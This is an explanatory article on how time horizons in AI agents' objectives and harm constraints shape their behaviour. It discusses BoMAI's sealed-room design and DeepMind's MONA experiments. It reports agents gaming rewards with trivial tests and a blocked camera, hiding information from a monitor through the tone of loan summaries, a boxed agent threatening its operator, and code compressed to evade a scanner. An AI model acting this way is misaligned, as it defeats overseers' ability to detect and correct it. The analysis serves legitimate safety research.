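# Myopic objectives and time-limited harm constraints in AI agents

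## What a time horizon is and where it can be placed

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. A time horizon is a point beyond which events stop counting for some purpose. Designers can put the horizon in the agent's goal, so that events after a certain time don't affect which plans are better. Or they can leave the goal without a time limit and put the horizon in a rule against causing harm, so that the rule covers only harm that occurs before a certain time. The two arrangements act on different parts of the agent's decision-making, and an agent with one can behave quite differently from an agent with the other, even though both seem to confine the agent to the near term.

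### How an agent compares plans

The usual model comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical feedback on its actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives a very general version. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that represents how good the situation is by the designers' standard. A policy, or plan, specifies what the agent will do after any history it might encounter. If the agent runs for m cycles, the value of a plan is its expected total reward, which is the average of the m-cycle totals for each way the environment might respond, weighted by probability. The agent chooses the plan with the highest value. Saying that such an agent wants or cares about something means only that the thing changes this expected total.

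Suppose an agent manages the stored water on a farm and makes one decision a day. If it sells the water, it earns 10 units of reward today and nothing later. If it irrigates the crop, it earns 3 units a day for ten days, starting today, or 30 in all. An agent that counts only today's reward will sell, but one that adds up four or more days of reward will irrigate, because irrigation earns 12 units in the first four days.

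The objective horizon is the time after which nothing counts for or against the goal. A myopic objective is a goal with a short objective horizon, which in the extreme case covers a single step. Hutter uses the single-step case for an agent that predicts the next digit in a sequence. Each reward depends only on the latest prediction, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring later rewards, though he adds that this approach is inadequate for more complicated problems. A far-sighted agent has a very long objective horizon, or none, and can plan towards distant results.

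Designers can also gradually reduce the weight of later results with a discount factor, written γ. This is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a result's weight once for each step it lies in the future. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) combines a discount factor with a cutoff by summing the terms γ^t × R(t) up to an end step h, so later rewards count for less and rewards after h don't count at all. With γ at 0.5, irrigating the farm is worth just under 6, so the agent sells. With γ at 0.9, irrigating is worth about 19.5, so the agent irrigates.

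Discounting is only loosely equivalent to setting a horizon, though researchers often treat it as another way of doing so. De Asis, Bennett and Sutton (2018), in *Predicting Periodicity with Temporal Difference Learning*, describe the discount rate as the parameter that adjusts an agent's "horizon of interest", and Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, call an agent myopic if it discounts future reward heavily. Hutter points out that a constant discount factor γ introduces a time scale of 1/(1−γ), which is ten steps for 0.9 and a hundred for 0.99. But only an end step gives later events zero weight. When γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away still has about 35 per cent of its weight, and a large enough reward at step fifty can still determine the agent's choice.

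Summing reward forever without discounting can also go wrong, because the agent may keep postponing its reward. Hutter imagines an agent that earns nothing on working days and one unit of reward on each day of holiday, and that may take l days of holiday after √l days of work. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. A longer life makes it worth working longer first, because the holiday grows as the square of the work. If its life never ends, the agent can put off the holiday forever and earn nothing. A discount factor slightly below 1 avoids this, and it also keeps the infinite sum finite provided the rewards are bounded.

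### Goals and side constraints

A goal ranks an agent's plans, while a side constraint rules out certain plans however well they rank. Moral philosophers know the distinction from cases like one in *The ethics of harming* (2024), a doctoral thesis from the University of St Andrews, in which you seem required to save five people rather than one, yet you may not throw a bystander onto a live grenade to shield five others from the blast. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, describes an AI with the same structure. Its designers give it rules for ranking its options and a set of safety constraints, and it takes the highest-ranked option that breaks no constraint.

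Suppose the irrigation water in the farm example seeps through the soil and floods a neighbour's cellar on day eight. A ban on causing harm rules out irrigation, so the agent sells its water for 10 even though irrigating would bring 30. If the designers instead subtracted a penalty of 15 for the flood, irrigating would still bring 15, and the agent would choose it over selling.

D'Alessandro notes that virtually every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a constraint that forbade any such chance would prevent an AI from acting at all. Designers can instead permit acts whose probability of being safe is above some threshold, but the choice of threshold is arbitrary, and the threshold alone doesn't help the AI pick the less harmful of two forbidden acts. In the definitions that follow, "no harm" assumes some such threshold.

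A constraint can also have a horizon. The constraint horizon, or cut-off, is the time after which harm caused by the agent no longer breaks the rule. It applies to when the harm occurs, not when the agent acts. In the farm example, if the ban covers only harm before day seven, a flood on day eight does not break it, so irrigation is allowed again even though the agent opens the valves on day one.

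The two designs can now have one formula each. Write r(t) for the reward at step t and E for the expected value. An agent with a myopic objective follows this instruction:

maximise E[ r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) ]

An agent with a far-sighted objective and a time-limited constraint follows this one:

maximise E[ r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + … ], choosing only among plans that cause no harm at any time t < H

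The objective horizon, T, is part of the quantity the agent maximises, while the constraint horizon, H, appears only in the test a plan must pass before the agent considers the plan's value. H can be a calendar date, a limit that moves forward with the agent, or a number of cause-and-effect steps.

### Foresight and running time

People also use "horizon" for two other quantities that are easy to confuse with T and H. The first is how far ahead the agent can foresee. An agent that can only guess at what happens more than a month ahead cannot plan usefully for next year, even if its objective gives next year's reward full weight. An agent with a one-day objective might predict the flooded cellar in every detail and still act no differently today. Unlike a limit in the objective, a limit that comes from poor foresight lasts only until the agent's model of the world improves.

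The other quantity is how long the agent runs. In Hutter's simplest case, this equals the objective horizon because the agent adds up reward over exactly its own lifetime. Holtman shows that the two can differ. His short time horizon agent plans only N steps ahead but acts forever, replanning at each step, so the end of its objective keeps moving forward. He also describes a safety interlock that halts an agent after a maximum number of steps. That agent's planning model omits the interlock, so the agent chooses actions as if it would never stop, and a project it has begun may well have effects after it halts.

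Training also has a time horizon, the episode. Knox and Stone distinguish continuing tasks, which go on indefinitely, from episodic tasks, which consist of unconnected bouts of activity that often end in success or failure. An episode is the period over which an agent's reward is added up in training. Designers can choose its length, but the finished system's aims may not end at the same point.

### The four combinations

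An objective can be short or long, and it can come with or without a time-limited ban. To tell these cases apart, suppose the farm's agent has a third plan, in which it also drains the neighbour's well and sells all the water today for 12 units, leaving the neighbour without water from today. The table shows what the agent does in each case, with no discounting.

| | No ban on harm | Ban on harm before day seven |
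|---|---|---|
| Only today's reward counts | Drains the neighbour's well (12 units) | Sells its own water (10 units) |
| Ten days' reward counts | Irrigates; the cellar floods on day eight (30 units) | Irrigates; the cellar floods on day eight (30 units) |

A myopic objective removes a class of motives but doesn't forbid any action. Holtman observes that his short time horizon agent will never invest in new capabilities that increase its reward only after its N steps, which makes its behaviour easier to oversee. But a myopic agent will still perform a harmful act if that act gives the most reward within the horizon. An agent that considers only today's reward drains the well because doing so gives 2 more units of reward than leaving it alone, so a ban is needed to stop it.

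The ban doesn't change what the agent with the ten-day objective does, because its best plan happens to do its damage on day eight, after the ban's time limit. A ban without a time limit would have made this agent sell its own water. The agent did not arrange for the flood to come late, and whether a far-sighted agent would have reason to delay harm in this way needs a separate argument.

Day seven to day ten is the uncovered period. The constraint horizon has passed but the objective horizon has not, so harm is permitted and can still serve the goal. An agent whose objective ends at or before the cut-off has no uncovered period, but it can still cause harm after the cut-off, because an action can benefit the objective early and do harm later.

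Early-benefit harm occurs after the cut-off, but the benefit from causing it comes before. For example, a builder guarantees a house for two years and skimps on the damp-proofing. The builder gets the saving at the sale, and the walls turn mouldy in year five. In late-benefit harm, both the harm and the benefit come after the cut-off. For example, a company buys a rival, promises to dismiss nobody for two years, and closes the rival's factory in year three. The workers lose their jobs and the company saves on wages after the promise has lapsed. An agent whose objective ended at the cut-off could still have a motive to skimp on the damp-proofing, but none to close the factory. Many plans have benefits on both sides of the cut-off. Irrigation, for example, brings benefits on six days before it and four days after.

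### Why anyone would limit a ban on harm

A ban on causing harm could cover late harm by having no time limit, but almost every act eventually has harmful consequences. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) makes this point about human morality. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people on the road. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a difference of milliseconds is likely to change which of some 200 million sperm fertilises the egg. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed a conception if it alters the course of 700,000 days in people's lives, so a single trip may not change one, but the risk is real. If it does, a different person is born, who drives, has children and affects other lives. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. Given enough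 time, a trip that changes a conception will have led to deaths that would not otherwise have happened.

The trip will also have prevented deaths, in roughly equal number as far as anyone can tell. The two might cancel out for someone who judges acts purely by their results, but not under a constraint against harm, which gives more weight to doing harm than to conferring an equal benefit or letting harm happen. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling enchanted dice for a dollar, where the roll will either save a life or kill someone. Anyone who accepts the constraint should refuse to roll. By the same reasoning, they should stay at home and do as little as possible, so that they merely allow future harms instead of causing them. MacAskill and Mogensen consider this conclusion absurd, and see it as a reason to doubt the usual constraints or to combine them with a demanding duty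 to improve the long-run future.

D'Alessandro applies the problem to AI. He writes that every action influences many later events, some of which will involve harm in expectation, so it is unclear whether a ban on all harm would permit an AI to take any action at all. A time limit would exclude most of these harms. If a drive today affects traffic and leads to a child being conceived, that child will not be driving for well over a decade, so a one-year limit would exclude any accidents the child or its descendants have. The drive could still cause a crash this afternoon, so the constraint still needs the probability threshold.

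The ban could also be narrowed by exempting consequences that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that no single probability threshold can define the unforeseeable, because a risk small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be far too large when a million are. They also reject an exemption for harm that comes about through other people's choices, since it would excuse an arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, proposes a narrower exemption. She argues that the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it when an act does not raise anyone's risk of harm, judged at the time of acting. D'Alessandro thinks this is the correct answer to the paralysis argument.

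A cut-off is cruder than Unruh's test but easier to apply, because it requires only a date for the harm, not a judgement about who was at greater risk beforehand. However, it exempts too much. The paralysis argument concerns harms that no one can predict or trace to a particular victim, whereas the mould in the builder's house is predictable and harms whoever lives there. A two-year cut-off exempts this harm, which Unruh's test would still prohibit.

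## Objectives that stop at a horizon

With a myopic objective, designers don't have to anticipate long-term schemes and forbid them one by one, because the agent gains nothing from a scheme whose rewards all arrive after the objective horizon. But a lot of useful work also takes a long time to produce results.

### Why the agent stops investing

Suppose an investment reduces an agent's reward by c units now and increases it by b units after d steps. Without discounting, an agent whose objective covers the next N steps values the investment at b − c if the increase comes within those steps, and at −c if it comes later, however large b is.

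If the farm's agent spends 5 units today on a second pump, the pump will bring in 4 extra units a day from day eight onwards. An agent that counts ten days of reward gains 12 units on days eight to ten, for a net gain of 7, so it buys the pump. An agent that counts only seven days would lose 5 units and gain none, so it refuses, and it would still refuse if the pump brought in 4 million units a day. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and no end step values the pump's future income at about 19 units today, so it buys the pump.

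The same reasoning applies to more worrying investments, such as acquiring money or influence, or behaving well for a year to win the overseers' trust and then abusing it. If the return comes too late to count, the agent has no reason to begin. But it invests as readily as any other agent when the return comes within the horizon. The seven-day agent would buy a pump that started producing returns on day three.

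A one-step agent, whose discount factor is in effect 0, won't give up anything today for a gain tomorrow. If designers instead add up reward within an episode, the agent can plan freely up to the episode's end. Because that end is fixed, the agent becomes less willing to give up reward now for later gains as the end gets nearer. On the first day of a ten-day episode, ten days of reward count, but on the last day only one does.

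Holtman's short time horizon agent carries out only the first action of each N-step plan before making a new one, so its horizon always stays N steps away. Its planning model is deliberately inaccurate, because it treats all N actions as maximising the same total, when the agent will be maximising a different total by the next step. Suppose a crop gains a unit of value every day and the agent can sell it only once. On Monday, an agent whose plans cover three days plans to sell on Wednesday. On Tuesday it plans to sell on Thursday, and it may never sell at all. A moving horizon can therefore produce behaviour that lasts much longer than N steps, even though each plan covers only N.

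Holtman sees two safety benefits in this kind of agent besides easier oversight. First, designers can be wrong about how to value events in the far future without any immediate effect on safety, because those events don't enter the agent's calculations. Second, the short horizon is a weakness that people could exploit if they had to fight the agent. They could prepare something that would defeat it after N + 1 steps, and it would have no reason to prevent this until the danger came within its horizon.

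### What the objective measures

A time limit determines when results stop counting but doesn't specify which results count. An objective can be defined over the state of the world, the agent's own experience, or its output, and a short horizon is much less reassuring for some of these than for others.

If the objective concerns the state of the world, such as how many paperclips exist by tonight, the agent still has a reason to gain any influence it can acquire and use by then. A more capable agent can do more in a day, so the same horizon restrains it less. An objective over the agent's own experience can also give it a motive to gather resources, for instance to run many simulations of itself having the experience that scores highest. An objective over output gives no such motive if it scores an answer without regard to the answer's effects. For example, a system that aims only to match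 a reference answer as closely as possible has no use for influence over the world, no matter how much it knows about gaining it.

A time limit isn't enough by itself. Suppose a forecasting system has an objective that covers one step and rewards accuracy. If it publishes a forecast that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. A forecast that the bank will survive might also come true if published instead. The one-step objective gives the system no reason to avoid picking whichever forecast would more reliably fulfil itself. Shortening the horizon doesn't help, because the forecast influences the depositors and is scored on the result within the same step.

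Any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about output. For example, designers could score each possible output by the number of paperclips it would lead to, and the agent would behave exactly as if its goal were to maximize paperclips. The two kinds of goal differ only if the output's score doesn't depend on its consequences, a property that is harder to define and check than a time limit.

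### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) keeps a reward-based objective but adds a physical barrier. The paper addresses the concern that a sufficiently capable reinforcement learner would take control of its own reward and neutralise anyone who might interfere. Its proposed agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI maximises reward only for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves the room.

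BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, and by then it has received all the reward it is trying to maximize. Power outside the room therefore can't increase that reward, even if BoMAI knows exactly how to get that power. Without the sealed room, it might be able to influence the outside world early enough to benefit, even with the same episode length.

This argument assumes that the agent is right about where its reward comes from. BoMAI learns by comparing many models of the world, and it plans with the one it considers most probable. Two models can fit everything it has seen so far and still give it different motives. For example, the reward might be the number the operator types during the session in one model, and the number that a record of the session shows after it ends in the other. As long as nobody alters the records, both models predict the same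 rewards, but an agent that believed the second would have a reason to get somebody outside to alter them. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if, roughly, it doesn't give the agent this sort of reason to influence the outside world.

BoMAI's prior is meant to favor benign models by making a model less probable the more computer memory it needs. This relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, which holds that any model that predicts accurately but isn't benign needs more memory than a true model of the room. The assumption is plausible, since a model that includes the outside world has more to represent. The paper proves that, with a severe enough memory penalty, the agent will very probably stop using models larger than the true one after some point. If the assumption holds, the models it uses from then on are benign.

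The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, among above-median systems on a public reinforcement learning leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. They offer this only as a proof of concept that the assumption can be tested. They compared systems in different environments, but the proof that relies on the assumption needs a comparison between rival models of the same environment.

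The result also holds only in the limit, after an unspecified number of episodes. A human mentor chooses the actions in some of these episodes, and BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument. The agent should learn quickly that an open door means no more reward, and the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly, long before the agent knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still has only informal claims about this early period. No computer could run the exact algorithm, so it is a theoretical design that practical systems might one day approximate.

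An agent that is indifferent to the outside world might still interfere with it. BoMAI could threaten the operator with damage outside unless he gave it a high reward, and it would have no incentive to disable the threat afterwards. Cohen and colleagues think this isn't extremely dangerous, because the agent can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. That wouldn't work if he carried out the agent's plan without knowing it, which they acknowledge could happen.

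### Approval in place of later rewards

A one-step agent is safe from long-term scheming but useless for many jobs, because the early stages often bring no reward. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), supplies foresight from outside the agent. After each action, an overseer estimates how much the action improved prospects for the rest of the task, and the agent receives this estimate immediately as part of its reward. The overseer can be a person, a set of coded rules or another AI model.

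In the table, r(i) is the ordinary reward at step i, A(i) is the overseer's approval of the action at that step, and T is the last step of the episode.

| Training objective | What the agent maximises at step i | Where its foresight comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | E[ r(i) + γ·r(i+1) + γ²·r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i)·r(T) ] | Its own later rewards |
| One-step | r(i) | Nowhere |
| MONA | r(i) + A(i) | The overseer's judgement |

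MONA addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. The usual remedy is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward, but this fails if nobody can recognise the behaviour as bad. Farquhar and colleagues concentrate on multi-step reward hacking, where the agent needs at least two steps to get the high reward. For example, an agent might first disable a sensor and then exploit its absence. Ordinary training passes the later reward back to the earlier action, so the agent learns to disable the sensor. Under MONA, that action needs an overseer's approval in its own right, and an overseer who sees no point in disabling the sensor has no reason to approve.

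The MONA paper explains this in terms of control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get a higher score by controlling that thing directly. In ordinary training, the current action affects later states and their rewards, and all of those rewards count, so the agent has control incentives over everything up to the end of the episode. A MONA agent has them only over the immediate result of its action, the reward for that result, and the overseer's approval. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, but not to set up opportunities to mislead the overseer later.

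The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. If the overseer waited to see the outcome and then approved of every action that led to it, those actions would still be rewarded for their later effects.

### What the agents did in three tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three artificial settings where they knew a multi-step hack was available. In the two tests with language models, both methods received the same feedback, so they differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions.

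In the programming test, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote ten test cases for a simple Python problem and then wrote code to solve it. A second language model scored the test cases for validity and correctness, but its instructions didn't include checking whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the code was based on the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The obvious way to game this reward was to write tests that almost any code would pass.

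After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then writing code that returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it repeated one test and wrote code that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward than the ordinary agent but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. This pattern held over ten runs of each method.

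It is less clear why the MONA agent didn't also write trivial tests, since they were correct and would seem to earn as much in the first step as thorough ones. Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, asked David Lindner, one of MONA's authors, about this in 2025. Lindner thought the scoring model probably gave comprehensive tests slightly higher scores, even though its instructions covered only correctness. The team hadn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that MONA removes the pressure towards easy tests, but the agent's good behaviour may also have depended on the slightly higher scores for better ones. The researchers had also prompted the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at these problems for training to improve it, and they believe the prompt affected learning in subtle ways.

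The loan test was about hidden information. The agent summarised an application for a $5,000 loan without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only its summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, which was to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Whether income exceeded expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

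The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher without setting off the monitor, and both agents' average monitor penalties were below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ordinary agent was conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the summary warned that she had very little disposable income. When they changed the nationality on many applications but kept the correct answers the same, the ordinary agent's score fell greatly, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

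The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The test still shows that long-horizon training can teach a model to pass coded information to itself.

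The third test, based on a design by Stuart Armstrong, used a small grid with two boxes, a hole, and a camera pointed at the hole. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed in and lost 0.01 for each move. The episode ended when the camera detected a box going in, or after 50 moves. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box, for a reward of just under 1. But an agent that blocked the camera with one box could push both in and earn nearly 2, or 1.5 if it used all 50 moves. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera. The MONA agent's approval was based on the value of each position to an agent that behaved as intended, and it pushed in one box and stopped.

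The grid was simple enough for the researchers to try every horizon from 1 to 50 steps. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, but they also helped it finish the task when the approval was poor. Even with a lot of random error in the approval, the agent usually did the job without cheating across a range of horizons. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe. In practice, designers won't know how many steps the shortest dangerous hack takes, so they would have to guess low.

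An agent with a shorter horizon can sometimes earn more total reward than one with a longer horizon. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which an agent looking one step ahead happens to take the path with the best total reward, 91, while one looking two steps ahead gets −91. A short-horizon agent could similarly carry out a long hack by accident if each stage happened to look good by itself. They consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for such a hack, but it means they can't prove that a given horizon rules out all hacks beyond a certain length.

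In another test, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding, including using opening bids as coded signals, but they never settled on one and ended up bidding normally, as they did under MONA. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether MONA prevents collusion between separate agents.

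### The burden on the overseer

MONA requires the people in charge to recognise a good action before its result is known, whereas in ordinary training they only have to recognise a good result, and the agent works out which actions led to it. In a game like Go, they would have to understand the value of every move instead of just checking who won. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA will almost by definition earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training. They think, for example, that MONA would have had great difficulty producing move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move at first looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant.

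Filan doubts that this move is the right example, because commentators found it strange but began to see its point once it was played. He thinks some opening moves introduced by Go programs are harder cases, because their merit becomes clear only about ten moves later. Lindner answers that, in general, people can judge ideas better than they can produce them. He often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent although he wouldn't have thought of it himself. An agent trained on such judgements could therefore become better at research than its overseer.

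Farquhar and colleagues prove a modest version of this. Suppose the approval for an action is the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over right after it. An agent that follows this approval perfectly will do at least as well as the expert, because it considers the expert's choice among its options and departs from it only for something better. If the approval instead reflects the value of perfect play from then on, the agent will play perfectly.

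This second result raises a difficulty for the safety case. Approval that accurately reports how much reward an action will eventually lead to makes the agent act exactly as ordinary training would, including any hacks that earn high reward. The equivalence also runs the other way. Let M(s, a) be any approval for taking action a in state s, and let s′ and a′ be the next state and action. An ordinary agent will value its actions at exactly M if it receives this reward at each step:

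R = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

The subtracted term cancels the value the agent expects from the next step, which leaves only M(s, a). So every one-step agent that follows approval has a long-horizon counterpart that makes the same choices. Any added safety therefore has to come from how the overseer determines approval, not from giving the feedback one step at a time.

The case for approval is that people's mistakes do less damage when they judge each action than when they specify a long-term reward. Even a small error in a long-term reward can give an agent reason to acquire power, because power helps it get whatever is mistakenly rewarded. In a well-known boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each manoeuvre would almost certainly have rejected the circling. Critics reply that an attentive person could also have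 changed the reward as soon as the circling began, so the benefit comes from close supervision.

The two sides disagree about how people judge an action. If an overseer can evaluate a complicated plan only by imagining its results, approval is a prediction of long-term reward and has the same faults as that reward. If people can also recognise good steps by other means, such as established methods and rules, approval contains information that an outcome-based reward lacks. The first possibility seems more likely when the agent is meant to find strategies that nobody has tried. The second is easier to defend if the overseer knows more than the agent, for example because several AI models help with the evaluation.

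In an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Filan put to Lindner, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer judges the opening paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. If the overseer imagines a book full of propaganda for AI and is persuaded by it, or expects the book to sell, the opening gets high approval. The agent is then rewarded for the first step of a long manipulation, even though its objective covers only that step. Lindner agreed that such a strategy could score highest under MONA, but he thought training was unlikely to find it. The preparatory steps of a hack, he said, usually look odd to a person and get less approval than ordinary work.

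Filan answered with a case where each small step would earn approval. An AI that designs chemicals happens to produce one that makes the overseer slightly euphoric. The overseer foresees giving a good rating later and so gives one now, which encourages a stronger version. Lindner's only objection was that this was improbable. They agreed that the danger comes from an overseer who can foresee the high reward but not the objectionable way it comes about. An overseer who foresees neither won't encourage the hack, and one who foresees both will reject it.

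In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the judgement of the summary with a simulation, in which a fixed copy of the model read the summary, made the decision, and returned its score as approval. The agent quickly learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the fixed copy responded to it. The same could happen with a prediction market in which traders bet on how well the agent's plan will turn out. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing about it. Methods that forecast outcomes more accurately give the agent more to learn from, but approval based on them also reintroduces more of the original problem.

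MONA also does not prevent a hack that fits into a single step, such as code that checks for the expected test inputs and prints the expected answers. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened in the programming test. Each step must therefore be small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent cannot do anything unacceptably dangerous within it. For a highly capable agent, that could mean very small steps, and the overseer would have to approve a great many of them.

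In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training the AI systems of the time with MONA, because they judged that those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They recommended better monitoring first, but warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in long-horizon training. Suppose an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send phishing emails, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the scanner's verdict feeds into the reward, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code until the scanner misses it. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They would make an exception to their advice against MONA when developers can't accept even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch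 them all. They also expected that MONA might become necessary once agents can reliably hide their hacks or prevent people from correcting them, though they didn't think it would be sufficient.

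## How a short-sighted agent can still do late harm

A myopic objective removes the motive for schemes whose benefits come late, but it also gives the agent no reason to protect anything whose value comes late. The motive for such schemes can still arise if successive agents help one another or if training produces longer-term aims than the designers intended.

### Using up what the objective doesn't count

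An agent manages a farm's water under an objective that counts only what happens within ten days. On day ten, the reservoir still holds enough water for next season's crop, which would be worth 300 units. A buyer offers 1 unit for all the water. The agent sells, because the crop's value would all arrive after day ten and so doesn't count toward its objective. The agent gains nothing from the crop's failure, and it would have no reason to drain the reservoir if nobody offered anything for the water, because it is indifferent to what happens after day ten.

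Discounting is less drastic than an end step. If an agent had no end step and a discount factor of 0.9 per day, it would value the 300-unit crop expected in fifty days at about 1.5 units today, so it would keep the water.

Sometimes the agent comes out ahead by delaying a loss until after its time limit. Suppose it counts only costs from the first ten days, and a worn pipe is due to burst on day seven at a cost of 8 units. The agent could spend 2 units on a clamp that holds until day eleven, when the pipe would burst and bring down the pump house at a cost of 40. The agent fits the clamp because 2 is less than 8. An agent with no end step would also count the 40, so it would let the pipe burst on day seven.

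### Losses beyond the search

Game-playing programs also push losses past a limit, but for a different reason. A chess program can't follow every line of play to the end, so it searches a fixed number of ply (one ply is one move by one player) and scores the positions it reaches. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the resulting errors the horizon effect.

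Berliner gives an example in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). A program playing White searches three ply, and Black's pawns are about to trap its bishop. If the bishop retreats, Black advances a pawn, and after White's next move the program scores the bishop as lost. The program then finds another line, in which it first pushes a pawn to attack a knight. Black captures this pawn, the bishop retreats, and the search reaches its limit. The final check considers only captures, and no capture wins the bishop yet, so the program scores the bishop as safe. But it has given away a pawn and will still lose the bishop. On its next turn, it would probably give up a rook for a bishop to delay the loss again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

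The same limit can make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White can force a pawn through to become a queen by making two bishop moves first. That takes longer than the program's three-ply search, so it pushes the pawn immediately and lets Black give up a knight to stop it. White still comes out ahead, but winning is much harder.

The chess program puts off losing the bishop because it wrongly predicts that this will prevent the loss, and a deeper search would correct the mistake. The farm's agent fits the clamp knowing that the pump house will collapse. A planner that delayed harm to get past a time-limited ban would also know the harm was coming, and better foresight would help it plan the delay. We therefore can't tell the cause of a harm from its timing. A better test is to improve the system's foresight and see whether the behaviour stops.

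Extending the search a little doesn't solve the problem. An early program by Richard Greenblatt searched each promising new line another two ply, which exposed threats that took one move to carry out but missed those that took two. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon was not enough, and that a program had to examine the positions at the end of its search as carefully as the earlier ones.

### When a shorter horizon means more risk

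An agent can also take more risks because it won't be around to bear the full loss. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, studied agents that must stop when their resources run out. In one example, a player starts with $1 and in each round either takes a sure $1 or tosses a coin to win or lose $10. If the money runs out, the game ends and the player owes nothing more. The toss is worth nothing on average to someone who must pay losses in full, but a player with $1 can lose only $1.

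With three rounds to play, tossing the coin first gives an expected final wealth of $6.875, and taking the dollar first gives $6.50. A player who wins the first toss has $11 and averages $13.75 with the best play from there. A player who loses has nothing, so the toss is worth half of $13.75. With ten rounds, taking the dollar every time leads to $11, while tossing first is worth only $10, because a loss now also costs nine rounds of income. Shortening the game to one round doesn't restore caution, because the toss is then worth $5.50, while taking the dollar leaves the player with $2.

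The paper's other main example is closer to an AI product. An assistant earns 10 points for a satisfied user and loses 20 for a dissatisfied one or 100 for a very dissatisfied one. The user leaves when the running total reaches zero. A moderate answer satisfies the user 90 per cent of the time and otherwise loses 20 points, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer satisfies the user 95 per cent of the time and otherwise loses 100, for an average of 4.5. But if the running total is 10 and only one exchange remains, the assistant can't lose more than 10 points with either answer. The averages become 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so the assistant gives the detailed answer and risks leaving the user very dissatisfied. It stops choosing this answer once the planned conversation reaches a length somewhere between 100 and 200 exchanges.

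A larger penalty wouldn't help, since the assistant already ignores most of the existing one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that designers would instead have to make another action more rewarding, which works reliably only if that action can't lead to the same bad outcome. The effect also depends on scarce resources, because an agent with enough in reserve to absorb any loss chooses the action with the best average outcome, whatever its time horizon.

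The researchers also gave the coin game to five language models, though they describe this test as qualitative only. Three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, tossed the coin in the three-round game and took the dollar in the ten-round game. When told to answer the three-round question without thinking, the same three took the dollar. Two models without extended reasoning took it in both games. These results are weak evidence that the models had worked out the effect of the horizon. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full $10 loss against the player in the ten-round game but not in the three-round game, so it changed its choice partly because it counted the loss inconsistently.

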